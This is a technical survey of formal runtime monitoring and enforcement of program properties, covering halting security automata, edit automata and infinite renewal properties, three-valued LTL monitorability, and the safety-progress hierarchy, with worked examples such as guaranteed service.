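Suppose that such a monitor is supposed to enforce guaranteed service, the rule that an s eventually follows every r. Give it the execution r w w w …, which breaks the rule. There are two possibilities:

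1. The monitor halts the system on reading the nth action, for some n. Then it also halts a system that attempts the same n actions but would serve the request at step n + 1, so it is not transparent.
2. The monitor never halts the system. Then all of r w w w … gets through, and the monitor is not sound.

The same argument works for any property Q that is not a safety property. By definition, some execution σ violates Q even though every finite prefix of σ can be extended to an execution that satisfies Q. If the monitor halts σ on reading the nth action, it also halts a valid execution that begins with the same n actions. If it never halts σ, it lets an invalid execution through. So a halting monitor that is both sound and transparent can enforce only safety properties, which rules out mixtures such as P as well as pure liveness properties.

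The problem is worse than the dilemma implies, because halting does not even make the output valid. If the monitor halts the system after letting r w w through, the run ends with an unanswered request, which violates guaranteed service just as waiting forever does.

Halting a system can violate a liveness property, but it cannot violate a safety property if the monitor halts the system before the bad thing happens. By condition (2), no acceptable run has an unacceptable prefix, so cutting an acceptable run short leaves an acceptable run.

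A halting monitor can be sound for guaranteed service only by halting the system before the first request r, because once a request gets through, the system might never serve it and the monitor cannot serve it instead. Such a monitor in effect enforces the safety property "r never occurs".

Schneider also considered a milder response, in which the monitor notifies the system that it has attempted a forbidden step and the system tries a different one. According to Schneider, allowing this as an alternative to termination does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. Requiring it would shrink the class, because some safety properties can leave a system with no acceptable next step. In both cases the system must choose the replacement step itself, whereas an edit automaton could insert one.

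### Safety properties that halting cannot enforce

The theorem shows that every property a halting monitor enforces is a safety property, but there are some safety properties that such a monitor cannot enforce, as Schneider noted in 2000.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a simple example of a policy, that no program may terminate. Termination is an observable event in the paper's model, so a violation happens at a definite step and the policy is a safety property. But when a program is about to terminate, the monitor can only respond by terminating it, which violates the policy. The same problem arises if a program must perform some action before it terminates. If the program tries to terminate without performing that action, halting it also violates the policy.

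In their other example, a trusted service lends a resource to one untrusted program at a time. Once a program has the resource, the service can neither take it back nor halt the program. The program announces when it has finished, and the service may then lend the resource to another program. The policy is that a program never uses the resource after announcing that it has finished.

An enforcer can easily detect when a program uses a resource after announcing that it is finished with it. By then, a second program may already have the resource, and the service cannot take it away from either program. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to suppress the announcement whenever the program might use the resource again. That requires predicting what the program will do, which is as hard as the halting problem, determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that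 no algorithm can solve it.

Schneider's conditions do not distinguish these two approaches, because both accept the same programs. Hamlen and colleagues therefore add a requirement based on program rewriting, in which a tool edits a program before it runs. The edited program must always satisfy the policy, and if the original already satisfied the policy, the edited program must behave equivalently to the original. They argue that a monitor's own interventions are part of the system's behaviour, so they must obey the policy as well.

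Rewriting can also enforce some policies that no monitor can. Suppose a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file did not exist. A monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, and no finite number of steps is always enough to determine whether the two match. A rewriter can avoid this comparison by editing the program so that directory listings leave the file out, which changes nothing for a program that would have ignored the file.

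### Limits on computation

A monitor also has to compute its test. Schneider left this requirement implicit in 2000. As Hamlen and colleagues explain, Mahesh Viswanathan made it explicit the same year by requiring that an algorithm can decide D for every finite prefix.

*Computational Analysis of Run-time Monitoring* (Kim, Kannan and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of a safety property that fails this requirement. A system outputs a string of 0s and 1s that encodes a program, then the symbol a, then another string that encodes an input, and then b forever. The run is acceptable if it never reaches b or if the encoded program halts on that input. If the program does not halt, the first b is a violation that nothing later can repair, so this is a safety property. But to recognise the violation, the monitor would have to solve the halting problem.

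The opposite rule, under which the encoded program must *not* halt, is slightly easier. The monitor can simulate the encoded program while the system runs and report a violation if the simulation halts. It will eventually detect every violation, but perhaps long after the first b has been emitted. This may be good enough for a monitor that only raises alarms, but an enforcer has to decide whether to allow the b before it takes effect.

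The boundary with liveness also depends on computability. In the model that Hamlen and colleagues use, a monitor can read the text of the program it monitors. With unlimited computing power, it could determine at the first step whether the program would ever halt, and reject it if not. Eventual halting, a liveness property, would then meet all three of Schneider's conditions. In effect, the monitor would enforce the safety rule "never start a program that will run forever". No real monitor can perform this test, because it is not computable.

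Monitors still have an advantage over tools that analyse a program before it runs. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do x, since this is another form of the halting problem. But a monitor only has to recognise x when it is the program's next step.

### Limits on memory

Security automata may have infinitely many states, but real computers have finite memory. Schneider's example is a rule that some variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, which requires the monitor to store a sum that can grow without bound. Schneider did not expect this to matter much in practice, because the policies that real systems enforce need only modest storage.

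In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) studied how the policies a monitor can enforce depend on what it can remember. According to Hamlen and colleagues, each restriction on memory determines its own class of enforceable policies. A monitor with no memory can enforce only outright bans, such as "x never occurs", while one that can tell every pair of prefixes apart can enforce every policy that meets Schneider's conditions.

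The "shallow history" automaton falls in between. It records which actions have occurred, but not their order or number. It can therefore ban Send after FileRead, which only requires knowing whether a FileRead has occurred. But it can't enforce a rule that allows Send only while no file is open, because its record is the same after "open, close", when Send is allowed, and after "open, close, open", when it is not.

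### Control and integrity

Schneider's design also requires that the monitor be able to stop the system from taking further steps. The monitor cannot stop time, for example, so it cannot enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds, although it can enforce one in execution steps.

The monitor's input must also match what the system does. The ban on Send after FileRead works only if the designers have identified every way to send a message, and some of these may be hard to find. Finally, the system must not be able to tamper with the monitor. Úlfar Erlingsson and Schneider built prototypes that insert the automaton into a program's code and store its state in variables that only the inserted code can access. This can reduce the overhead of monitoring, but users then have to trust the tool that inserts the code.

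Where designers put a monitor affects what it can detect. Ammann's traffic lights already had a hardware safety unit outside the controller, and Ammann proposed adding a kernel inside the controller. If a short circuit turns on two conflicting green lights, the hardware unit can detect this, but the kernel may miss it because it has access only to the controller's commands, which may be safe. However, the hardware unit applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds at every junction before conflicting traffic gets a green light. If an engineer has set a delay of six seconds at a dangerous junction and faulty software waits only five, only the kernel can catch the error.

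## 2002 to 2012: monitors that hold back and insert actions

A monitor that can only halt a system can do nothing useful about a request that is still waiting for an answer. By 2000 many security tools could also run code their designers had written to handle violations, but nobody had worked out which properties this made enforceable. Bauer and colleagues took up the problem in 2002 by treating the monitor as a transformer of runs. Schneider's automaton recognises acceptable runs and cuts the others short, while an edit automaton reads the run of actions the system attempts and writes the run of actions that take effect. The property has to hold only for the run that the edit automaton writes.

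### Two rules

In the version that Ligatti and colleagues published in 2005, an edit automaton has a set of states Q (possibly infinite), an initial state, and a computable transition function

δ : Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·}),

where A is the set of actions and · means "no action". The inputs to δ are the current state and the action the system is attempting. The output is a new state together with either an action or ·, so the automaton has two possible moves:

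- If δ returns an action, the automaton outputs that action and leaves the attempted one waiting, to be read again at the next step. This is insertion.
- If δ returns ·, the automaton discards the attempted action and outputs nothing. This is suppression.

Other responses are combinations of these. To let an action through, the automaton inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To replace x with w, it inserts w and suppresses x.

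### Editing without delay

In 2002, Bauer and colleagues required what they called precise enforcement, in which an edit automaton must let each action of a valid run take effect before moving on to the next. They proved that even though such an automaton can hold back and insert actions, it can enforce only safety properties if the system may attempt any sequence of actions and stop at any point.

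Guaranteed service, the rule that an s eventually follows every r, shows why. The run r s is valid, so the automaton must output r as soon as the system attempts it. The system might then stop and leave the request unanswered. The automaton cannot add the missing s later, because it acts only when the system attempts something. It could insert an s immediately after every r, but then it would no longer output r s in step with the system. The same argument applies to any property for which extending an invalid finite run can make it valid.

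The result changes if the enforcer is designed using information about how the system can behave. Suppose a tool edits the program in advance so that it always attempts a special "stop" action before it exits. If the automaton reads "stop" after r w, no s is coming, so the automaton can insert one before the program ends. A program might also get stuck in a loop without attempting any action, so Bauer and colleagues suggest a timer that sends the automaton a signal with the same effect. They apply the idea to programs that must release a resource within a fixed number of steps. If the program reaches the limit without releasing the resource, the automaton releases it.

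Suppression is useful on such systems too. In another of their examples, a published policy lets programs acquire a resource, use it at most twice and release it. The operators then find that their system cannot handle the load and want to allow only one use. A halting monitor would stop a program at its second use, before the program released the resource. A suppression automaton drops the second use and lets the program go on to release the resource.

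Both examples depend on knowing that certain runs cannot occur. For a completely unconstrained system, the enforcer needs to be able to delay actions.

### Holding back until the run is valid

Ligatti and colleagues no longer required the enforcer to keep pace with the system, and they extended the theory from finite runs to infinite ones. They kept soundness and transparency, and their main theorems use the strictest form of transparency, which requires the enforcer to output a valid run unchanged, action for action. This definition compares complete runs and ignores timing, so the enforcer may hold an action back for any length of time, as long as it eventually releases it if the run is valid.

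Their construction uses a buffer. Each time the system attempts an action, the automaton tests whether all the actions attempted so far, including the new one, form a valid finite run. If they do not, the automaton suppresses the new action and stores it in the buffer. If they do, the automaton outputs the buffered actions, then the new one, and empties the buffer. Meanwhile, the system carries on as though all its actions had taken effect.

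Here is the construction at work on the specification P, under which x never occurs and an s eventually follows every r.

| Attempted action | Is the whole input valid so far? | Released at this step | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | no | nothing | r |
| w | no | nothing | r w |
| s | yes | r w s | empty |
| w | yes | w | empty |
| r | no | nothing | r |
| x | no | nothing | r x |

After the x, no continuation can make the input valid, so the automaton never releases anything again.

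The automaton does not need the buffer to enforce a safety property. Under such a property, every prefix of a valid run is also valid, so the automaton releases each action immediately until the first bad one and suppresses everything from then on. It therefore behaves like one of Schneider's halting monitors.

### Infinite renewal

The construction works for a class that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. A property Q belongs to this class if, for every infinite run σ,

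σ ∈ Q ↔ infinitely many prefixes of σ are in Q.

The right-hand side holds exactly when every prefix of σ can be extended to a longer prefix of σ that is in Q. A renewal property may therefore allow a run to become invalid repeatedly, as long as it always becomes valid again.

P is a renewal property. Suppose first that an infinite run satisfies P. If it contains infinitely many s's, the prefix ending at each s is valid, because one s answers every request before it. If it contains only finitely many, no r comes after the last one, so every prefix from that point on is valid. Conversely, suppose that infinitely many prefixes of a run are valid. Then the run satisfies P, because an x or an unanswered request would make every prefix from that point on invalid.

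The theorem is that an edit automaton can enforce Q, with valid runs coming out action for action, if

1. Q is an infinite renewal property,
2. the empty run is in Q, and
3. an algorithm can decide, for every finite run, whether it is in Q.

The proof uses the fact that, at every moment, the automaton has released exactly the longest valid prefix of the input so far and buffered the rest. If an infinite input is valid, it has infinitely many valid prefixes, so every action in it belongs to some valid prefix and is eventually released, which makes the output identical to the input. If an infinite input is invalid, it has only finitely many valid prefixes. The automaton releases the longest of these and nothing afterwards, so the output is finite and valid.

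The second condition guarantees that a valid prefix always exists. It is also unavoidable, because a system might attempt nothing, and the output is then the empty run. The third condition lets the automaton carry out its test at each step.

Renewal is almost the exact limit of this kind of enforcement. Since the system may stop after any action, the output must be valid whenever the automaton has finished processing one. An infinite run that comes out unchanged must therefore have infinitely many valid prefixes, unless the automaton never finishes processing some action. Suppose that only two runs are valid, the empty run and the infinite run s w w w …. After s, the only valid continuation is w forever, so the automaton can stop reading once it has read s and output s w w w …, whatever the system does next. The automaton thus enforces this property, which is not a renewal property because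 s w w w … has only one valid prefix, the empty run.

Ligatti and colleagues add an exception to make the theorem exact. An infinite valid run may have only finitely many valid prefixes if one of its prefixes has no other valid continuation and the automaton can compute the rest of the run from that prefix. They consider the exception of little practical importance, and it is hard to think of a real system where it would matter, because the enforcer would have to be able to do the system's entire job.

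An engineer could not build the original construction directly, because it has infinitely many states, which store the whole history. *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (Bielova and Massacci, 2008) gave a finite version for properties that a deterministic Büchi automaton can describe, with the added convention that the automaton accepts a finite run if it ends in an accepting state. An example is the two-state automaton for P, with states idle and pending. The enforcer follows the same transitions and queues actions while the automaton is in pending. When the automaton returns to idle, the enforcer outputs the queued actions. If an action has no transition, as with x, the enforcer outputs nothing from then on. The queue may still grow without limit, even though the number of states is finite.

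### Valid output and unserved customers

If a request arrives and the system then waits forever, the attempted run is r w w w …. Only the empty prefix of this run is valid, so the automaton keeps buffering actions and releases nothing. The output is the empty run, which satisfies P because it contains no request, even though the customer's request is never answered.

The enforcer keeps each request out of the output until the system answers it, so no request takes effect without an answer. Whenever the enforcer finishes processing an action, every request it has released has been followed by an s. This is a condition on finite runs, which the enforcer can check step by step. The enforcer does not make the service happen, so whether it outputs anything still depends on the system.

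The guarantee is useful when a half-finished job is worse than none. If a bank transfer fails after the debit but before the credit, the account holder would much rather neither had happened. The guarantee is of little use when people need the job done, since a hospital patient who presses a call button gains nothing from a system that discards unanswered calls.

This dependence on the empty run also explains why small changes in a rule's wording affect whether it can be enforced. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a run must contain some action, such as an audit. No edit automaton can enforce this rule, because the empty run contains no audit. But an edit automaton can enforce the rule that a run which does anything must eventually perform an audit. It holds everything back until the first audit and then lets everything through, so a program that never performs an audit has no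 effect on the outside world.

### Which properties qualify

Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties and some mixtures of the two. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018), renewal properties are the same class that temporal logicians call response properties. The table sorts the main examples from Ligatti and colleagues.

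| Property | Kind | Infinite renewal? |
|---|---|---|
| A run that does anything eventually performs an audit | liveness | yes |
| Users may obtain credentials and must then log in, but never as root | mixture | yes |
| The run consists of complete, valid transactions | often a mixture | yes |
| The run terminates | liveness | no |
| The run never terminates | liveness | no |
| Every resource the program opens is eventually closed, with two or more resources | liveness | no |

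In the login example, a run that only obtains credentials is invalid, but a later login makes it valid. If a run includes a login as root (the account with full control of the machine), no later action can make it valid. On a system without root logins, the same rule becomes a pure liveness property, and the automaton can still enforce it by holding back each request for credentials until the user attempts to log in. This works if the user's software can do without the credentials until then.

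Transactions are the most natural use of the buffer. A run is valid if it consists of any number of complete transactions, so an infinite run is valid exactly when it keeps completing them. Transactions can also have a safety requirement. If starting a transaction and then triggering a self-destruct makes it permanently invalid, the enforcer never releases that transaction or anything after it.

The automaton cannot enforce termination because every finite run satisfies it. Transparency therefore requires the automaton to release each action as soon as it reads it, so an infinite run comes out in full and violates the property. The automaton cannot enforce nontermination either, because no finite run satisfies it. An infinite run has no valid prefix at which the automaton could release its buffer, and releasing nothing produces the empty run, which is also invalid.

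The failure of the last property in the table is more surprising, because the property closely resembles guaranteed service. Suppose a program opens resource 1, opens 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, closes 3, and so on forever. It closes everything it opens, so the run is valid. But after the start at least one resource is always open, so only the empty prefix is valid. Because the automaton holds back actions until nothing is open, it never outputs anything, even though the program is well behaved. This can happen with only two resources if the program always reopens one before closing the other.

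P avoids the problem because a single s answers every outstanding request. If each customer needed a separate answer, the specification would fail in the same way. Somebody is nearly always waiting on a busy server, so an enforcer that released its buffer only when nobody was waiting would block even a server that answers everyone promptly. With one resource, or one customer at a time, the jobs cannot overlap, so the property is enforceable again.

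If every run of the system is finite, these distinctions disappear. The definition of renewal restricts only infinite runs, so every property is then a renewal property. This agrees with a theorem in *Edit automata* (2005), the journal article that developed the 2002 work. By that theorem, edit automata can enforce any property of a terminating system, provided that the property accepts the empty run and an algorithm can check it. It is often reasonable to assume that a small script terminates, but not that a web server does.

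### Actions that an enforcer cannot fake

A monitor can buffer an action only if the system can continue as though the action had happened, so it can't hold back an email when the system needs the reply to continue. Ligatti and colleagues traced this limit to their model's assumption that the monitor can do whatever the outside world does with the system's actions.

Guaranteed service can fail for the same reason. Suppose r is a message to a server on the far side of the enforcer, and s is the server's reply. The enforcer holds r back until it reads s, but the server never sends s because r never reached it, so the system waits forever. Without the enforcer, the run would have been r w s. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the enforcer's actions do not change the attempted run.

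Some actions also change their meaning if they are delayed, such as an order for shares at the current price. Others return something the program needs. Bauer and colleagues give the example of an input operation, because a program may be unable to continue if the enforcer suppresses its attempt to read data. A program with a direct connection to an output device may bypass the enforcer.

A virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer in software, can fake much more than a simple monitor. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can pretend to execute a long series of actions and reveal them only once they are known to be valid. This helps with actions inside the machine, such as changes to files, but not with actions that need a response from outside it.

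Khoury and Hallé conclude that the renewal properties are an upper bound on what such enforcers can do in practice. They distinguish actions that an enforcer can both block and insert from those it can only block, only insert, or only observe. For example, they class sending email as an action that the enforcer can block but not insert, so it can refuse to send a message but cannot postpone it and send it later on the program's behalf. Earlier work had treated as enforceable the rule that a program must release a resource within a fixed limit. To enforce this rule and leave valid runs unchanged, the enforcer must be able to block and insert every action that occurs between acquiring the resource and releasing it.

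Even when the enforcer can fake every action, releasing the buffer may go wrong. An edit automaton outputs one action at a time, but the formal definition of soundness applies only to the complete output, so it assumes that the automaton finishes each release. If the power fails after r has gone out but before s has, the outside world is left with an unanswered request. Ligatti and colleagues compare their construction to a well-established database technique for handling such failures, in which the database records planned changes in an intentions file before making them and uses the file to complete them after a crash. This works well for changes to stored data, which a computer can safely repeat. It is less help with a cash machine that crashes while paying out, because the file may not show whether the customer got the money.

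### How much an enforcer may change

An edit automaton can also replace a sequence of actions with an equivalent one. In Bauer and colleagues' apple market example, taking apples and then paying is equivalent to paying and then taking them, so the automaton may swap the two actions. A looser definition of equivalence lets the automaton change valid runs in more ways and makes more properties enforceable.

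Khoury and Hallé first considered an enforcer that may add any actions it can produce, as long as everything the system attempted still appears in the output. It may insert an s after every r, which strict transparency forbids. It can also close a file that a program has left open, or open one just before the program writes to it. If it can insert and block every action, it can enforce every property except a few special cases, without storing an indefinitely long part of the run.

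Khoury and Hallé then considered the reverse, an enforcer that may delete actions but not add any. If every deletion counts as harmless, this enforcer can enforce every property that accepts the empty run by deleting everything. They take this as evidence that transparency, defined this loosely, requires too little, because they don't regard deleting everything as useful enforcement.

Ligatti and colleagues' definition rules out this extreme case by requiring each property to accept both of two equivalent runs or reject both. If the empty run were equivalent to every other run, the only properties left would be the one that accepts everything and the one that accepts nothing. Their theorem on renewal avoids the problem because it requires the monitor to output valid runs unchanged. They also stated a theorem for equivalence in general, but they found the class of enforceable properties so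 hard to describe that the theorem largely restates how the automaton works.

### What happens to invalid runs

Bielova and Massacci tried to prove that the edit automaton Bauer, Ligatti and Walker had drawn by hand for the apple market enforces its policy according to the theorem in *Edit automata*, but they could not. When they used the construction in the theorem's proof to build an automaton for the same policy, it treated invalid runs differently from the hand-drawn one.

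The table gives some of their comparisons. The number in brackets is the number of apples.

| Attempted run | Output of the hand-drawn automaton | Output of the constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|
| pay(1), take(1) | take(1), pay(1) | pay(1), take(1) |
| take(1), pay(2), take(2) | warning | nothing |
| take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2) | warning, take(2), pay(2) | nothing |
| pay(1), browse, pay(2), take(2), browse | browse, warning | nothing |

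On the valid run, the outputs differ only in ordering that is irrelevant under the policy. On the invalid runs, the hand-drawn automaton issues warnings and sometimes lets a later, valid purchase go through. The constructed automaton releases the longest valid prefix, which is empty in these cases. Bielova and Massacci call this repair "amputation". They named such machines Ligatti automata and showed that they are only a special kind of edit automaton.

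The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose the system serves one customer, attempts x once, and then serves every later customer correctly. The constructed automaton releases only the first r s, so a single forbidden attempt cuts off every later customer. Another edit automaton could drop the x and go on holding and releasing requests as before. Any operator would prefer the second automaton, but the formal definition does not rank it higher, because both are sound and leave valid runs unchanged.

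The hand-drawn automaton also has faults. On the run take(1), pay(2), take(2), Bielova and Massacci expected it to cancel the unpaid apple and let the purchase of two apples through, but it only issues a warning. In the third run in the table, it drops a harmless "browse". These faults arise partly because Bauer and colleagues had stated the market policy only in English. Their description doesn't specify what should happen if a customer pays for one apple, browses, and then pays for two, but an automaton must define a response to that case.

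Bauer, Ligatti and Walker also built Polymer, a language and system for monitoring untrusted Java programs. It lets engineers keep a security policy in one place instead of scattering checks throughout the code, where they are hard to understand and slow to update. Bielova and Massacci warn that an edit automaton written in Polymer need not match the one that the theorem guarantees to be correct. For engineers who start from a formal policy, their finite construction yields an enforcer that provably fits the policy, but that enforcer still cuts invalid runs short.

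If one edit automaton processes the output of another, it may insert an action that the first one exists to prevent, a problem that halting monitors do not have. Bauer and colleagues note that this cannot happen when the two automata deal with entirely different actions, and they propose analysing other pairs in advance to see which are safe to combine. They also suggest that an enforcer send the monitored program an error signal that it can handle and recover from, because if the enforcer drops an action without notifying the program, a harmless program may fail later for no visible reason.

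Bielova and Massacci left open how a policy should specify the repair of a bad run. They pointed out that the existing theory classifies only whole runs as valid or invalid, so it doesn't identify which part of an invalid run to fix. Khoury and Hallé later proposed a partial answer, that an enforcer that deletes actions should remove only those that violate the policy and preserve the valid behaviour around them. This rule is easy to apply to the ban on x, because the offending action is x itself. It gives no guidance on r w w w …, where the violation is a missing s and the only thing to delete is the request itself.

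## Since 2006: what an observer can decide from a finite prefix

An observer has to decide whether the run r w w w … has gone wrong, not repair it, but no finite prefix is enough to decide that. Since 2006, researchers in runtime verification have worked out which properties leave a monitor unable to reach a verdict. The properties that can be monitored are not the same as those that can be enforced. For example, an edit automaton can enforce guaranteed service, even though no observer can ever reach a verdict on it.

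### Three verdicts

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of G and F, makes every formula either true or false of an infinite execution. A monitor has read only a prefix, so Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, add a third verdict. (This is Andreas Bauer, not the Bauer who worked on edit automata.) For a property Q and a prefix α, the verdict is

- *true* if αβ ∈ Q for every infinite continuation β,
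- *false* if αβ ∉ Q for every infinite continuation β, and
- *unknown* otherwise.

A prefix is good if its verdict is "true" and bad if its verdict is "false". Both terms come from earlier work by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. The verdicts "true" and "false" are final, since every continuation of a good prefix is also good, and the same holds for bad prefixes.

One of their examples is a common fault in C++ programs. These programs set up certain global objects before the main function starts, in an order the language leaves undefined. If a thread starts during this phase, it may try to use a lock that does not exist yet. The rule is ¬spawn U init, which means no thread may start until initialisation has finished. The monitor's verdict is unknown until one of the two events occurs. If a thread starts first, the verdict becomes false. If initialisation finishes first, it becomes true, and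 the operators can switch the monitor off. With only two verdicts, the monitor could not distinguish a program that is now certain to obey the rule from one that hasn't broken it yet.

To build a monitor, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart translate the formula and its negation into Büchi automata. They mark the states from which each automaton could still accept some infinite continuation. A prefix is bad if no run of the formula's automaton on it ends in a marked state, and good if the same is true of the negation's automaton. The resulting monitor gives each final verdict as early as possible. In the worst case, its number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the monitors they built for practical specifications were small.

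For guaranteed service, G(r → F s), the construction produces a monitor with a single state, whose verdict is always unknown, because every prefix has both acceptable and unacceptable continuations. A monitor can confirm some other liveness properties, although by definition none of them has a bad prefix. For example, "s occurs at least once" has good prefixes, and the monitor's verdict becomes true at the first s.

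### Ugly prefixes and monitorability

A prefix is ugly if none of its finite continuations is good or bad. A monitor that has read an ugly prefix may as well stop, because its verdict will stay unknown. For guaranteed service, every prefix is ugly, including the empty one. Other properties have ugly prefixes only on some runs. One example is the rule that the first action must be r and that s must then occur infinitely often. The verdict is false immediately if the run begins with w, but the monitor never reaches a verdict if it begins with r.

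Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined monitorability in 2006 relative to what the monitor has already read. A property is monitorable after α if α has some finite continuation that is good or bad. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a property monitorable, without qualification, if it has no ugly prefix:

∀α ∃β: αβ is good or αβ is bad.

Every safety property passes this test. If some continuation of a prefix α violates the property, the violation shows in a finite prefix, so α has a bad finite continuation. If no continuation violates it, α is already good.

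Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart checked how often practical specifications fail the test, using a collection that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues had gathered from real projects. For 43 of its 97 usable LTL formulas (44%), the monitor had a single state and its verdict was always unknown. The other 54 had no ugly prefixes.

Bauer (2010) proved in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* that deciding whether a formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can therefore check a formula before anyone builds a monitor, using memory polynomial in the formula's length, which may be far less than building the monitor takes. No quick test of the formula's syntax can replace this algorithm unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time. Deciding whether a formula expresses a safety property is also PSPACE-complete.

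### Monitorable properties with undetectable violations

The specification P requires that x never occurs and that an s eventually follows every r. Appending x to any prefix makes a bad prefix, so P has no ugly prefixes and is monitorable by the definition above. Yet the run r w w w … violates P, and the monitor's verdict on it stays unknown forever.

The monitor for P gives the same verdicts as a monitor for "x never occurs", so the demand for service has no effect on it. A prefix is bad for P only if it contains x, and no prefix is good for P, because an x could always come next. An engineer who learned that P was monitorable and saw no alarms might wrongly conclude that customers were being served.

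*What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) gives two automata that show how a small change can make a property monitorable. In the plain version, the system must eventually acknowledge every request. The strict version also forbids a new request while an earlier one is outstanding. Here r is a request, s an acknowledgement and w anything else.

| State | r | s | w |
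|---|---|---|---|
| idle (accepting) | go to pending | stay | stay |
| pending, plain version | stay | go to idle | stay |
| pending, strict version | go to broken | go to idle | stay |
| broken, strict version only | stay | stay | stay |

The plain version is guaranteed service and is not monitorable. The strict version is monitorable because any prefix can continue with r r, which puts the automaton in the "broken" state permanently. Neither monitor detects that a request has gone unanswered forever. In the same way, any property becomes monitorable when combined with a ban on some unrelated action that the system could attempt at any time.

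If the monitor for a safety property outputs "unknown" forever, the run satisfies the property, because every violation has a bad prefix. This inference does not hold for every monitorable property. The monitor for P outputs only "unknown" on both r s w w w … and r w w w …, although only one of these runs satisfies P.

### What a monitor promises

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, attribute much of the confusion to definitions of monitorability that don't state what the monitor will do. Their example is the requirement that a system never fail and eventually succeed. Like P, this property combines safety with progress, and only some published definitions count it as monitorable. They propose classifying properties by the guarantees a monitor can provide.

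| Promise | Properties for which some monitor can keep it |
|---|---|
| It detects every violation | safety properties |
| It detects every satisfaction | guarantee properties |
| After every prefix, it could still reach a verdict | properties with no ugly prefix |
| It could reach a verdict on at least one run | properties with at least one good or bad prefix |
| It never gives a wrong verdict | all properties |

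A guarantee property, which many authors call a co-safety property, is one for which every execution that satisfies it has a finite prefix that is enough to show this. An example is "s occurs at least once". A monitor can meet the requirement in the last row by never giving a verdict.

If runs can stop at any time, a monitor can detect every violation and every satisfaction of a property only if the property accepts every run or accepts none. The monitor must return "true" or "false" for the empty run, before the system has done anything. Since verdicts are final, it then returns the same verdict for every run.

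Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability only relative to a prefix, so their definition has two readings. The usual reading requires a property to be monitorable after every prefix, and the weaker one requires this after at least one. Aceto and colleagues think the weaker reading is closer to what was intended, since Pnueli and Zaks called a property non-monitorable if it was not monitorable after any prefix. The rule "either a success comes before any failure, or recoveries happen infinitely often" is monitorable only under the weaker reading, because an initial success is a good prefix but an initial failure is an ugly one.

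The right choice depends on what the monitor is for. A monitor that checks the input to a critical component should catch every violation, which is possible only for safety properties. If engineers use the monitor as a lightweight way to catch some bugs alongside other methods, a weaker guarantee may be enough. Calling both kinds of property "monitorable" hides this difference, which is important to anyone relying on the monitor.

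In *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, Peled and Havelund classify properties separately by violation and by satisfaction. A finite prefix may reveal a property's violations always, only sometimes or never, and the same is true of its satisfactions. This gives six classes, and each property belongs to one for violation and one for satisfaction.

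| Property | Violations show in a finite prefix | Satisfactions show in a finite prefix | Free of ugly prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x never occurs | always | never | yes |
| s occurs at least once | never | always | yes |
| P | sometimes | never | yes |
| every r is eventually followed by s | never | never | no |
| the first action is r, and s occurs infinitely often | sometimes | never | no |

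The "sometimes" in the row for P means that a monitor will not reach a verdict on every execution, which the word "monitorable" does not make clear. The test for ugly prefixes is still needed, because P and the property in the last row belong to the same two classes but only P passes the test. Peled and Havelund also provide algorithms that determine which verdicts are possible, both before the system starts and while it runs. A tool could use them to alert its operators when further monitoring has become pointless.

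### The safety-progress hierarchy

Safety and guarantee are the two lowest classes in a hierarchy that Zohar Manna and Pnueli developed. Each of the four basic classes is defined by how many of a run's finite prefixes must meet a given condition, such as "no request is outstanding". The other two classes, obligation and reactivity, come from combining properties in the basic classes with "and" and "or".

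| Class | Typical formula | Prefixes that must meet the condition | Monitorable | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | all | all | all |
| Guarantee | F p | at least one | all | all |
| Obligation | G p ∨ F q | combinations of safety and guarantee | all | all |
| Response | G F p | infinitely many | some | all |
| Persistence | F G p | all but finitely many | some | only those that are also response properties |
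| Reactivity | G F p ∨ F G q | combinations of response and persistence | some | only those that are also response properties |

The obligation class contains the safety and guarantee classes. The response and persistence classes each contain obligation, and reactivity contains every property that LTL can express. The hierarchy also separates liveness properties from one another, which the division into safety and liveness does not do. For example, F s, G F s and F G w are all liveness properties, but F s is in the guarantee class, G F s in response and F G w in persistence.

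Response properties are the same as infinite renewal properties, so P is a response property. Guaranteed service is also a response property and, despite its name, is not a guarantee property.

The monitorable properties do not form one of these classes. Every obligation property is monitorable, because safety and guarantee properties are, and combining monitorable properties with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another monitorable property. Bauer reports that Falcone and colleagues at first concluded that the monitorable properties were exactly the obligation properties, and later corrected this. Their strict acknowledgement rule is a counterexample, because it is a monitorable response property outside the obligation class.

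### Why an enforcer can manage without a verdict

Falcone and colleagues conclude that the enforceable properties are exactly the class of response properties, which agrees with the earlier result on infinite renewal. They consider enforcers with unlimited but finite memory that must leave acceptable runs unchanged and cut unacceptable ones back to their longest acceptable prefix. This is possible only if every unacceptable infinite run has a longest acceptable prefix.

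An enforcer cannot guarantee the persistence property F G p, which requires p to hold permanently from some point on. Suppose p means that the copies of a database agree, and a finite run counts as acceptable if it ends with the copies in agreement. If the copies alternate between agreeing and disagreeing forever, the infinite run is unacceptable, but it has infinitely many acceptable prefixes and therefore no longest one. The enforcer has to release everything so far each time the copies agree, so it eventually releases every event in the unacceptable run.

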